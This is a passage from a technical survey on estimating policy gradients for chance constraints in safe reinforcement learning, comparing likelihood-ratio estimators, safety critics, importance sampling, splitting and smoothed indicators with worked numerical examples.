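*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) limits the probability of entering an error state, which ends the episode. An episode can enter such a state only once, so the violation indicator is a sum of per-step costs that are 1 on entry and 0 otherwise. Standard methods for expected costs can therefore estimate the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki learn value functions instead of following a policy gradient.

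*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow and others, 2017) is closer. According to Montenegro and colleagues, it proposed a policy gradient computed from whole trajectories, and considered chance constraints on costs as well as constraints on tail averages. In those chance constraints, the unsafe event is the total cost crossing a limit. A joint constraint is a special case of a limit on total cost, so a gradient for the total-cost event covers it too. The 2022 paper cites both works in passing and doesn't compare their methods with its own.

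The underlying identity is even older, since Mestres and colleagues credit its general form to Glynn (1990). The claim that Chen and colleagues were first is therefore only narrowly defensible. They stated and proved the formula for the event that every state of a trajectory is safe, without requiring the episode to end at a violation. They also put it in a form that any policy-gradient algorithm can use.

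### Weighting unsafe trajectories or safe ones

SPG-REINFORCE gives weight to safe trajectories, whereas E[I(τ) S(τ)] gives weight to unsafe ones. The two gradients differ only in sign, so −(1 − I(τ))S(τ) has the same mean as I(τ)S(τ), but one can need far more samples than the other.

In the one-step example at θ = 0, the unsafe-weighted estimator returns ξ if ξ is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The safe-weighted estimator returns 0 if ξ is above 2 and −ξ otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.0540, but their variances per draw are 0.128 and 0.866. Dividing these variances by the squared mean gives relative variances of about 44 and 297. A standard error of 10% of the mean therefore requires about 4,400 draws with the first estimator and about 29,700 with the second.

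With a batch of 100 draws, the safe-weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.093 around a true value of 0.054, so in more than a quarter of batches it has the wrong sign and implies that larger actions are safer. Every unsafe draw here has a positive score, so the unsafe-weighted estimate never has the wrong sign, but it is zero in the one batch in ten that contains no violation.

To see where the extra noise comes from, expand the safe-weighted estimator:

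−(1 − I(τ))S(τ) = I(τ)S(τ) − S(τ).

This estimator is the unsafe-weighted estimator minus the score. The score has mean zero because the trajectory probabilities sum to 1 for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting the score therefore leaves the mean unchanged, but it adds a random term from every trajectory, including the large majority that were safe.

More generally, a program can use (I(τ) − b)S(τ) for any constant b, which is known as a baseline. Unsafe weighting corresponds to b = 0 and safe weighting to b = 1. For a single parameter, the baseline with the lowest variance is

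b = E[I(τ) S(τ)²] / E[S(τ)²],

which is 0.131 in the example.

| Baseline b | Relative variance per draw | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weight unsafe draws) | 44 | 4,400 |
| 0.023 (the violation probability) | 42 | 4,200 |
| 0.131 (the best constant) | 38 | 3,800 |
| 1 (weight safe draws) | 297 | 29,700 |

Even the best constant baseline reduces the number of draws needed by only about 13% compared with no baseline. The baseline matters here mainly because a poor choice requires many more draws. If a program estimates b from data, it should use trajectories other than the one it is weighting to avoid a small bias in the gradient estimate.

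Weighting the score by safe outcomes instead of unsafe ones can increase the variance more in long episodes than in the one-step example. If the squared score has about the same average on safe and unsafe runs, the variance is roughly (1 − p)/p times as large, which is a factor of 43 for p = 0.0228. The factor is only about 7 in the one-step example because unsafe draws have unusually large scores.

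Safe weighting is the better choice when most trajectories are unsafe. At θ = 4, where 97.7% of draws are unsafe, the two figures swap, and the relative variance is 44 for safe weighting and 297 for unsafe weighting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is zero on every unsafe episode, which slows learning. This matters early in training, when a policy may have hardly any safe episodes to learn from. Once violations are rare, their estimate is nonzero on almost every run, but those runs contribute mostly noise. A program can handle both phases by changing b as training proceeds.

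Unsafe weighting also allows a saving within each trajectory. Chen and colleagues (2023) note that their safety formula multiplies every score by the outcome of the whole episode, whereas the policy gradient for rewards multiplies each score only by the rewards that follow the action. Montenegro and colleagues likewise do not list a step-by-step version of the estimator for chance constraints.

But a partial version exists. Once a trajectory has entered an unsafe state, or its total cost has passed the limit and costs can't be negative, later actions can't change the indicator. Their scores contribute zero on average, so the program can leave them out. If a drone collides at step 10 of a 100-step flight, the program only needs to add up the scores of the ten actions before the collision. Weighting by safe runs has no equivalent, because a run doesn't count as safe until its last step.

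### Giving the policy its remaining budget

The estimator is correct for any policy whose log-probabilities the program can differentiate, but it can't make up for information the policy lacks. This matters for limits on total cost, because the right action may depend on how much cost the trajectory has already incurred.

For example, a delivery drone flies out and back. On half of all days, a headwind makes it use one unit of battery on the way out; on the other days, the outward flight uses none. On the way back, the drone can take a fast route, which uses one unit and saves ten minutes, or a slow route, which uses none. The cost limit on battery use is ℓ = 1, so a trip is unsafe only if the drone met a headwind and then took the fast route. The tolerance is δ = 0.05.

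If the policy's only input is the drone's position, it has to take the fast route with the same probability a on both kinds of day. The violation probability is a/2, so a can be at most 0.1, and the drone saves one minute per trip on average.

A policy that also takes the remaining budget as an input can choose the fast route whenever a unit is left. This saves five minutes on average and never breaks the limit. If the policy also takes the fast route on 10% of headwind days, the average saving rises to 5.5 minutes and the violation probability is exactly the 5% allowed.

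Adding the budget as an input also makes the gradient more specific. Without it, the derivative of the violation probability with respect to a is 0.5, so the constraint discourages the fast route every day. With it, the policy learns two probabilities, one for days with a unit left and one for days with nothing left. Every unsafe trip is a headwind trip, so the derivative is zero for the first probability and 0.5 for the second. Training can then make the drone more cautious only on days when caution helps.

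The policy generally needs the time as an input too. A drone with one unit of budget left can use it on the final leg of a trip, but should probably save it if several windy legs remain. If the constraint discounts later costs, as in Lu and Yi's setting, the time also determines how much of the budget an action uses.

In Lu and Yi's policy-gradient algorithm, the policy takes as inputs the state, the time and the same rounded remaining budget that restores the Bellman recursion. The likelihood-ratio formula needs no correction for the extra inputs, because a trajectory's states and actions already determine its remaining budget at every step. The program evaluates log π_θ with the budget and time among its inputs.

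Rounding gives the budget a finite number of values but makes the constraint stricter. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up, so rounding can't hide a violation but may make some safe trajectories count as unsafe. With a grid of 0.1 and 100 steps, rounding the costs can overstate the total by almost 10. The gradient estimate doesn't require rounding, and a neural network can take the exact remaining budget as an input.

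A policy that takes its budget as an input may also learn to behave badly once the total cost has passed the limit, because the chance constraint then no longer discourages further costs. If the size of an overrun matters, the designer needs a second constraint, such as a limit on the average cost.

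## Reducing the variance when violations are rare

If an estimator is zero on every safe run, the number of unsafe runs limits its precision. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that rarely earn a reward. Here, the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample is the magnitude of its mean divided by its root mean square. If the reward is zero except on an event of probability ε, this ratio is at most √ε.

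The bound becomes √p when the violation indicator replaces the reward. At θ = 0 in the one-step example, √p is 0.151 and the unsafe-weighted estimator reaches 0.149. To do much better, a program has to use information from safe runs or make unsafe runs more common.

### The safety critic

A drone that misses a wall by five centimetres and one that stays five metres away both count as safe, although the first was far more likely to crash. A safety critic captures this difference by estimating the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, given the current state and action.

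Chen and colleagues use such a critic in SPG-Actor-Critic, the second estimator in their 2023 paper. It starts from SPG-REINFORCE, whose term for step t is G₁∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ). Here Gₜ is 1 if the states from sₜ to s_T are all safe and 0 otherwise, so G₁ covers every state after s₀. Let Bₜ be 1 if the states up to sₜ are all safe and 0 otherwise. If the starting state is safe, then G₁ = BₜGₜ₊₁.

Once the policy has chosen aₜ, both Bₜ and the gradient of the log-probability are fixed, and only Gₜ₊₁ is still random. Replacing Gₜ₊₁ by its conditional mean therefore leaves the expected value of the term unchanged. That mean is

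Qₜ(s, a) = P(sₜ₊₁, …, s_T are all safe | sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

and the gradient becomes

∇P(every state is safe | s₀) = E[Σₜ Bₜ Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) | s₀].

An episode that becomes unsafe at step 15 now contributes its first 15 actions, whereas SPG-REINFORCE discards it.

The program has to learn Qₜ. One way is a recursion that starts from Q_T = 1 and works backwards:

Qₜ(s, a) = E[1[sₜ₊₁ is safe] × Qₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a].

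After each observed transition, the training target for Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is 0 if the next state is unsafe and Qₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) otherwise, with aₜ₊₁ drawn from the current policy. Chen and colleagues instead fit the critic directly to the observed values of Gₜ₊₁ by least squares. Their targets don't depend on the critic's own estimates, but each episode provides only a noisy 0 or 1.

Many safety critics discount future risk. The critic in *Recovery RL* (2020), for example, multiplies the estimated risk of a violation at the next state by a factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 50 steps counts as a risk of only 0.61. The discount is useful when there is no final step. If a robot can circle safely forever, any risk value satisfies the undiscounted recursion, because the recursion only sets the risk equal to itself. Castellano and Min (2024), in *Learning safety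 critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, analyse this problem for deterministic systems and find a spurious solution alongside the meaningful ones. Using a fixed horizon and giving the critic the time as an input removes the ambiguity without a discount.

### How much a perfect critic helps

In the one-step example the action determines the outcome, so a perfect critic only reproduces the violation indicator. We can give the critic something to average over by splitting the noise into two independent parts, the policy's own randomness, ε, and a gust of wind, η, each with variance 0.5. The outcome is x = θ + ε + η, so p(θ) and its derivative are unchanged, but the score is now 2ε. The critic now gives the probability that x stays below 2 given the action, averaged over the gust.

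| Weight on the score at θ = 0 | Relative variance with observed outcomes | Relative variance with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, as in the two SPG estimators | 632 | 596 |
| Violation | 51.7 | 15.4 |
| Violation minus 0.0228 | 49.6 | 13.3 |

The critic reduces the variance by a factor of more than three if it gives the probability of violation, but by only 6% if it gives the probability of safety. Weighting the score by safety keeps its noise on every safe run, as it does with observed outcomes, so it is better to replace Qₜ with 1 − Qₜ and reverse the sign of the gradient.

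Chen and colleagues prove a variance theorem for their estimator, but it compares only the sums of the weights, G₁ and BₜQₜ, without the score. They call the claim about the gradient "merely an intuition", and it does not always hold.

Suppose a robot loads two crates onto a cart, placing each on the left with probability a = 0.5, and the cart tips over if both are on the same side. The derivative of the violation probability with respect to a is zero. A crate on the left has a score of 2 and a crate on the right has a score of −2, so the scores cancel on every safe run, and SPG-REINFORCE always returns zero. With a perfect critic, the first crate has a weight of 0.5 and contributes 1 or −1, while the second has a weight of 1 if the run is safe and 0 if it isn't. The total is always 1 or −1, so the critic raises the variance from 0 to 1.

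Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) explain the general reason in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. Replacing a single random quantity with its conditional mean never increases its variance, but doing so separately for each term of a sum also changes the covariances between terms, which can increase the variance of the sum. The cart is a contrived case, and a critic may well help in most tasks, but only experiments can show that.

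### The experiments with SPG-Actor-Critic

Chen and colleagues first tested both estimators on a navigation task with five obstacles, a horizon of T = 20 and a target safety of 0.95. They trained each for 250,000 episodes in five independent runs. Both approached the target safety with similar returns, but the version with the critic did so faster and with less variation between runs.

The critic in this task was a sigmoid function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned numbers setting its steepness and midpoint. Such a critic works only if it uses the distance after the move. A critic that used the position before the move would give every action the same weight, and the estimated gradient would average zero. The new position is easy to calculate here because it is the old position plus 0.05 times the chosen velocity.

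The multiplier settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with the critic. The two values should agree if both methods reach the same solution, because the multiplier is the ratio at which the reward and safety gradients balance. A biased critic could explain the gap, but so could different final policies. The reported values are also averages over training.

The second task was a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the episode, again with a target of 95%. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and evaluated each policy on 200 episodes.

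| Method | Average share of safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

Only the version with the critic met the target, and its return was close to the unconstrained policy's. With 2,000 evaluation episodes per method, the sampling error in the two-point gap between the SPG estimators is about 0.7 points, not counting differences between training runs. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the critic itself improves the final policy.

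The third set of experiments used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard collection of simulated robots and hazards. The baselines were DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, and DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a limit on cumulative cost.

| Task and method | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, DDPG | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
| PointGoal1, DDPG-Lagrangian | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
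| PointGoal1, SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1, DDPG | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1, DDPG-Lagrangian | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1, SPG-Actor-Critic | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

Each method was used to train ten policies, and each policy was evaluated five times. If the spreads are standard deviations across policies, the five-point safety advantage over DDPG-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is weak evidence, at about one standard error. The higher return on CarGoal1 is clearer, at nearly three standard errors. A mean of 79.88 with a spread of 39.94 would result if eight policies were almost perfectly safe and two were never safe, in which case no policy would be close to the mean.

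The meaning of the safety column is also unclear. The share of safe episodes among 50 would be a multiple of 2%, but these figures are not. Either each evaluation contained many episodes, or the column shows something else, such as the share of safe time steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic because it left out SPG-REINFORCE.

### What a wrong critic does

If the program uses an estimate Q̂ₜ in place of Qₜ, the error in the average gradient is

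E[Σₜ Bₜ (Q̂ₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ)) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

An error in the critic biases the gradient unless it is the same for every action in a state, in which case it averages out. Drawing more samples from the same critic doesn't remove this bias. In the example with wind, a critic that places the safety limit at 2.2 instead of 2 gives an average gradient of 0.035 instead of 0.054.

Such errors are likely when violations are rare, because the critic has few examples of them to learn from. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a safe action earns no reward and an unsafe one earns a reward of 1. The cost model is trained on data with no violations, so it predicts zero cost for both actions and the policy picks the unsafe one. Real violations then raise the multiplier at every update, but the multiplier scales a predicted cost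 difference of zero, so the policy never changes.

Some methods are deliberately conservative. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training, and adds a cost near unsafe states the agent has visited. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost critics on different random samples and penalises disagreement between them. The last two methods limit expected cost, but examples are scarce there too.

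A sign that the critic is failing is that the multiplier keeps rising while the observed frequency of violations does not change. A program can often catch the problem earlier by comparing the critic's predictions with the outcomes of fresh runs. With the limit misplaced at 2.2, the average predicted violation probability would be 1.4%, while the observed frequency would be 2.3%.

### Importance sampling

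Importance sampling draws actions from a density q that makes violations more common than under π_θ, and corrects for the change by multiplying each result by the weight w = π_θ/q. The gradient estimate is the average of wI(τ)S(τ), where S is still the score of the original policy. This estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every action that contributes to the gradient.

In the one-step example at θ = 0, we can draw x from a normal distribution centred on the limit, 2, instead of on 0. Each sample then has weight exp(2 − 2x) and score x.

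| Draw x | Outcome | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 1 | 0 |
| 2.01 | Unsafe | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 2.5 | Unsafe | 0.050 | 0.124 |
| 3 | Unsafe | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 4 | Unsafe | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Half the draws are now unsafe, and each of those contributes at most 0.271. Under ordinary sampling, 2.3% of draws contributed 2 or more and the rest contributed nothing. The relative variance falls from 43.9 to 1.97, so reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 200 draws instead of 4,400.

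The advantage grows as violations become rarer. In this table the sampling distribution is always centred on the limit:

| Safety limit | Violation probability | Relative variance, ordinary sampling | Relative variance, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 43.9 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 745 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 31,700 | 4.25 |

*Safe Start* (2026) summarises the general result that good variance-reduction methods for estimating a small probability p usually reduce the variance from order p to order p², up to a logarithmic factor. The number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

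A poor choice of q can be worse than not using importance sampling. If q is centred on 5, nearly every draw is unsafe, but the relative variance is 144. About two thirds of the true gradient comes from draws between 2 and 2.5, which q produces once in 200 draws, with weights of up to 12. Most batches of 100 contain no such draw. Estimates from these batches tend to be too small, and they look precise because the large weights are missing.

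### Weights over a long horizon

The weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its actions. (The dynamics drop out, as they do in the score.) Suppose the policy draws a standard normal number at every step and the sampling distribution shifts its mean by 0.5:

| Steps | Mean weight | Median weight | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 | 11 |
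| 100 | 1 | 0.000004 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

After 100 steps, almost every weight is close to zero, and a few very large ones keep the mean at 1. Liu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, as the horizon grows, the weight tends to zero with probability 1 while the variance of the weighted total reward grows exponentially.

The number of steps is only part of the problem, because the weights become unmanageable when the sampling distribution also changes actions that have little to do with the violation. Many small shifts in the right direction produce no more variance than one large shift. For example, if a run is unsafe when the sum of its 100 draws exceeds 20, shifting each draw by 0.2 makes half the runs unsafe, and the relative variance of the gradient is again 1.97.

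A program can at least stop multiplying weights and adding scores at the first violation. The later weights average 1 whatever happened before, so leaving them out introduces no bias. Stopping there also never increases the variance, because it replaces the whole estimate with its conditional mean. A similar shortcut for rewards, which weights each reward only by the actions up to that reward, has no such guarantee. In a two-step example by Liu and colleagues, it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24.

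Another option is to change only the starting conditions, so that each run has one weight. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes both this and the step-by-step version for evaluating the Go2 robot, which failed about once in 2,800 simulated runs. For a gradient, however, the most dangerous starts aren't always the most useful, because a run that fails whatever the policy does adds noise but no information about how to change θ.

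A sign of degenerate weights is that one or two unsafe runs account for most of the estimate, which then jumps whenever another such run appears.

### Finding a good sampling distribution

The ideal distribution for estimating p is the distribution of trajectories given that a violation occurs, but its normalising constant is p itself. Practical methods approach it gradually. The cross-entropy method, in the form given in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), repeats three steps:

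1. Draw a batch from the current sampling distribution and compute the weights relative to the original one.
2. Select the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, but go no further than the actual safety limit.
3. Refit the sampling distribution to the selected draws, using their weights.

In the one-step example with a very large batch, the worst tenth of the original draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, so the mean moves to 1.76. More than a tenth of the next batch exceeds 2, so the method now selects all the unsafe draws. Their weighted average is 2.37, so the mean moves there and stays. The relative variance is then 1.89, slightly lower than with a distribution centred on the limit.

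*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a driving problem with about 500 dimensions. The method found 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios as ordinary sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. These gains are useful, but much smaller than the factors of hundreds or thousands in the Gaussian example.

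Later methods learn a sampling rule for each step. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an adversary and train it towards the ideal distribution. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a language model to produce another model's rare outputs more often, with a penalty that keeps the weights stable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

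These three works estimate the probability of an event for a fixed system, whereas training needs a gradient for a policy that keeps changing. Two other works are closer to this setting. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) runs the cross-entropy method inside a policy-gradient loop, though it optimises a tail average. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) chooses the sampling policy to minimise the variance of the gradient, but for ordinary rewards.

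A learned sampling distribution can also settle on one kind of failure. If it mostly produces collisions with the left wall, collisions with the right wall become rare in the sample and get huge weights when they occur. The usual protection is to draw a fraction ν of runs from the original distribution, which limits every weight to 1/ν, although those runs seldom contain a violation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound its weights. If increasing ν or restarting the search from a different point makes the estimate rise suddenly, the sampling distribution was probably missing a type of failure.

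Some methods reuse past violations. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays rare extreme samples more often. This strengthens the learning signal, but replaying a violation provides no information about other ways to violate the constraint.

### Splitting

Splitting copies the runs that get close to a violation and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. It works because a small probability can be written as a product of larger ones. Suppose one drone flight in ten comes within eight metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within four metres, one in ten of those within one metre, and one in ten of those collides. The collision probability is then 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand.

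The program runs 1,000 flights and saves the state of each one that comes within eight metres. It then starts 1,000 new flights from those states with fresh random draws, and repeats this at each level. If the stages were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 19%, compared with 158% for ordinary sampling with 4,000 flights. Ordinary sampling would also most likely produce no collisions.

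To estimate the gradient, the program keeps the score of each run's entire history, including the part it inherited, and multiplies the estimated violation probability by the average score of the unsafe runs. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) notes that engineers have combined the indicator-times-score formula with subset simulation, a form of splitting.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, but it doesn't need a formula for the dynamics. Garcia, Bermolen and Jonckheere (2025) show in *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* that restarting stagnant runs from promising states can exponentially increase the chance of reaching a rare state. They consider importance sampling inapplicable when the dynamics are unknown. In policy optimisation, this limitation applies to the environment's noise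 but not to the policy's actions, whose probabilities the program can compute.

The main difficulty is choosing a measure of closeness and its levels. Distance works for a drone that drifts towards a wall, but not for one whose motor fails without warning, because such flights skip the intermediate levels. With a poor measure, the program copies the wrong runs, so most of the final unsafe runs descend from only a few original ones, and repeating the whole procedure gives very different estimates.

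For a joint constraint, an alternative is the estimator in *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) for the probability that at least one of J events occurs. Its relative variance with n draws is at most (J − 1)/n, however rare the events are. For 100 steps, about 10,000 draws guarantee a relative standard error of at most 10%. The estimator requires the violation probability of each step and a way to sample runs in which a given step is unsafe. Power systems with Gaussian noise can meet these requirements, but a neural policy in a black-box simulator generally can't.

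### Conditional Monte Carlo and state-dependent baselines

Conditional Monte Carlo replaces a random outcome with its exact conditional mean, given some of the random draws. The critic is a learned version of this. If the designer knows the distribution of the last gust of wind, a formula can replace the critic without bias. In the wind example, this reduces the relative variance from 51.7 to 15.4. The reduction depends on how much the averaged-out noise affects the outcome, so if the variance hardly changes, that noise seldom matters.

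A state-dependent baseline replaces the constant b with a prediction V(sₜ), so the weight on the score at step t is I(τ) − V(sₜ). Like b, the prediction doesn't depend on the action, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged even if it is wrong. This makes it safer than replacing the outcome with a critic, whose errors can bias the gradient.

A baseline helps less when violations are rare than when they are likely. If 1% of runs from a state end in a violation, subtracting 0.01 from the weight reduces its mean square only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. If 90% do, subtracting 0.9 reduces it from 0.90 to 0.09.

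A badly fitted baseline can increase the variance. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) reports that this may have happened in its experiments. The program can detect such an increase by computing the gradient estimates with and without the baseline on the same runs and comparing their variances.

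## Differentiating through a model by smoothing the indicator or integrating along rays

The likelihood-ratio estimator does not use information about how a crash would have changed if the drone had flown a little further from the wall. A differentiable model provides this information through the derivative of every state in a trajectory with respect to θ. However, the violation indicator is a step function, so its derivative is still zero on almost every run. The program can replace the step with a smooth function or, if the noise is Gaussian, compute an exact probability along straight lines through the space of noise values.

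### Writing the trajectory as a function of fixed noise

Reparameterisation separates the randomness from θ. The program draws noise from a fixed distribution and computes the action from it, so a Gaussian policy becomes aₜ = m_θ(sₜ) + σεₜ, where m_θ(s) is the average action in state s and εₜ is standard normal. The environment must also be a known function of the state, the action and some noise ξₜ:

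sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ).

Once all the draws are fixed, the trajectory is a deterministic function of θ. The one-step example, x = θ + ξ, already has this form.

Let Dₜ be the derivative of the state sₜ with respect to θ. The starting state does not depend on θ, so D₀ = 0, and the chain rule gives

Dₜ₊₁ = (∂f/∂s) Dₜ + (∂f/∂a) [(∂m_θ/∂s) Dₜ + ∂m_θ/∂θ].

The term in square brackets is the change in the action, which arises because both the state and the policy's parameters are slightly different. Machine-learning software gets the same result by working backwards from the last step, a method called backpropagation through time. This takes only a few times as much computation as simulating the run, however many parameters the policy has.

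The model can be a set of equations of motion, a differentiable simulator or a neural network trained on recorded transitions. The policy can be deterministic if the environment is noisy enough.

### Replacing the step with a smooth function

As before, let g be the amount by which a run exceeds the safety limit, so that g is positive on unsafe runs. Choose a smooth function Ψ that rises from 0 to 1, and replace the violation indicator with Ψ(g/h), where h is the smoothing width. The smoothed violation probability is p_h(θ) = E[Ψ(g/h)], and its gradient is

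∇p_h(θ) = E[(1/h) ψ(g/h) ∇_θ g],

where ψ is the derivative of Ψ. Differentiating run by run is now valid, because the slope of the smoothed indicator is bounded.

The factor ψ(g/h)/h is large for runs near the limit and almost zero for the rest. It is a kernel, the same kind used to estimate a probability density from a sample. The smoothed gradient therefore estimates the density of runs at the limit, multiplied by the average rate at which those runs move as θ changes. As h shrinks, it approaches the surface formula for ∇p(θ), but computing it doesn't require finding a point exactly on the surface.

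In the one-step example, let Ψ be the normal distribution function Φ. A draw x then contributes φ((x − 2)/h)/h to the gradient. Smoothing has the same effect as adding independent normal noise with standard deviation h to the outcome, so the average gradient at θ = 0 is φ(2/√(1 + h²))/√(1 + h²), compared with a true derivative of 0.0540.

| Width h | Average smoothed gradient | Error | Relative variance per draw |
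|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1038 | +92% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0720 | +33% | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.0572 | +5.9% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.0548 | +1.5% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0540 | +0.015% | 520 |

(The variances are relative to the square of the smoothed gradient.)

A narrow kernel gives a gradient estimate with high variance because few draws contribute to it. In a batch of 100, about 16 draws lie within 2h of the limit when the kernel width h is 0.5, but only about two when h is 0.1. For small h, the relative bias is about 1.5h² and the relative variance per draw is about 5.2/h. The width that minimises overall error is about 0.4 for 100 draws, 0.14 for 10,000 and 0.06 for a million.

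Smoothing hardly improves on the likelihood-ratio estimator here. At the best width, it takes about 3,700 draws for a root-mean-square error of 10%, compared with 4,400 for the unsafe-weighted likelihood-ratio estimator, which is unbiased. Smoothing's advantage is much larger when most of the noise comes from the environment. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and wind supplies the rest of the variance, the score is large and mostly unrelated to whether the run is safe, so the relative variance of the likelihood-ratio estimator rises from 44 to about 820. The smoothed estimator is unaffected, because x responds to θ in the same way wherever the noise comes from.

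A sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−g/h)), is a common alternative to Φ. Its kernel has a standard deviation of 1.8h, so a sigmoid with h = 0.5 smooths about as much as a normal distribution function with h = 0.9. The width has the same units as the safety margin, so limits on distance and battery charge generally need different widths.

For a joint constraint, the program must first combine the margins of all the steps. If it takes the largest margin, only the worst step of each run contributes to the gradient. *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* (2018) describes earlier work that replaces the maximum with a smooth log-sum-exp function, κ ln Σₜ exp(gₜ/κ). This function exceeds the true maximum by at most κ ln T, which is 0.46 for 100 steps and κ = 0.1, so it makes runs look slightly less safe than they are.

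Bernhard, Liers and Stingl, in *Single and joint chance-constrained optimization with continuous distributions*, instead sum the squared constraint violations. This sum is smooth and equals zero exactly when every constraint holds. However, its derivative is also zero on every safe run, so runs that almost violate a constraint contribute nothing to the gradient.

### Shrinking the width

A program can start with a wide kernel and narrow it in stages, using each solution as the starting point for the next stage. *A tractable approximation of non-convex chance constrained optimization with non-Gaussian uncertainties* defines such a sequence of smooth problems.

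A wide kernel is most useful early in the optimisation, when the true gradient may be too small to follow. For example, if the noise in the one-step problem has a standard deviation of 0.2, the true derivative at θ = 4 is only about 4 × 10⁻²². With h = 1 the smoothed derivative is 0.057, which is heavily biased but large enough to move θ back towards the limit.

Bernhard and colleagues prove two results about shrinking the width to zero, assuming that the constraint functions are continuous and the set of decisions is closed and bounded. If a sequence of decisions satisfies the smoothed constraints, any limit of that sequence satisfies the original chance constraint. If the decisions are also globally optimal for the smoothed problems, the limit is globally optimal for the original one. They acknowledge that the second result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the smoothed problems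 are generally not convex and their global optima are hard to find.

The batch size limits how narrow the kernel can be. The best width in the one-step example shrinks only as the fifth root of the number of draws, so a batch 100 times as large makes the best kernel only 2.5 times narrower. Van Ackooij, Pérez-Aros and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Moreau envelope of nonsmooth conic chance constrained optimization problems*, describe a trade-off between "precision" and "computability" as a smoothing parameter approaches its limit. *Solving CCPs via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (2019) warns that some smoothed constraints become very flat when the probability of safety is close to 0 or 1, so their gradients can be inaccurate or even wrong.

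### Smoothings that err on the safe side

A symmetric smoothing can accept a policy that breaks the chance constraint, because it assigns 0.5 to a run exactly at the limit. Suppose a policy slightly exceeds the limit on 8% of runs and stays well inside it on the others. Its smoothed violation probability is about 4%, so it passes a 5% constraint.

A one-sided smoothing avoids this by never falling below the violation indicator. Its mean is then at least p(θ), so keeping that mean below δ guarantees the chance constraint. This is an inner approximation, because it permits only a subset of the policies that satisfy the constraint. Hoffmann, Klöppel and colleagues (2017), in *An Inner-Outer Approximation Approach to Chance Constrained Optimization*, pair it with an outer approximation, which permits every policy that satisfies the constraint and some that violate it.

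Mohagheghi, Geletu and colleagues (2018), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow Using the Inner-Outer Approximation Approach*, give the smoothing function as

Θ(τ, s) = (1 + m₁τ) / (1 + m₂τ exp(−s/τ)),

where τ plays the role of h, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants with m₂ < m₁/(1 + m₁). This is a sigmoid multiplied by 1 + m₁τ and shifted by τ ln(1/(m₂τ)), so that it has already risen above 1 when s reaches zero. The inner constraint is E[Θ(τ, g)] ≤ δ. The outer constraint applies the same function to safety and requires E[Θ(τ, −g)] ≥ 1 − δ.

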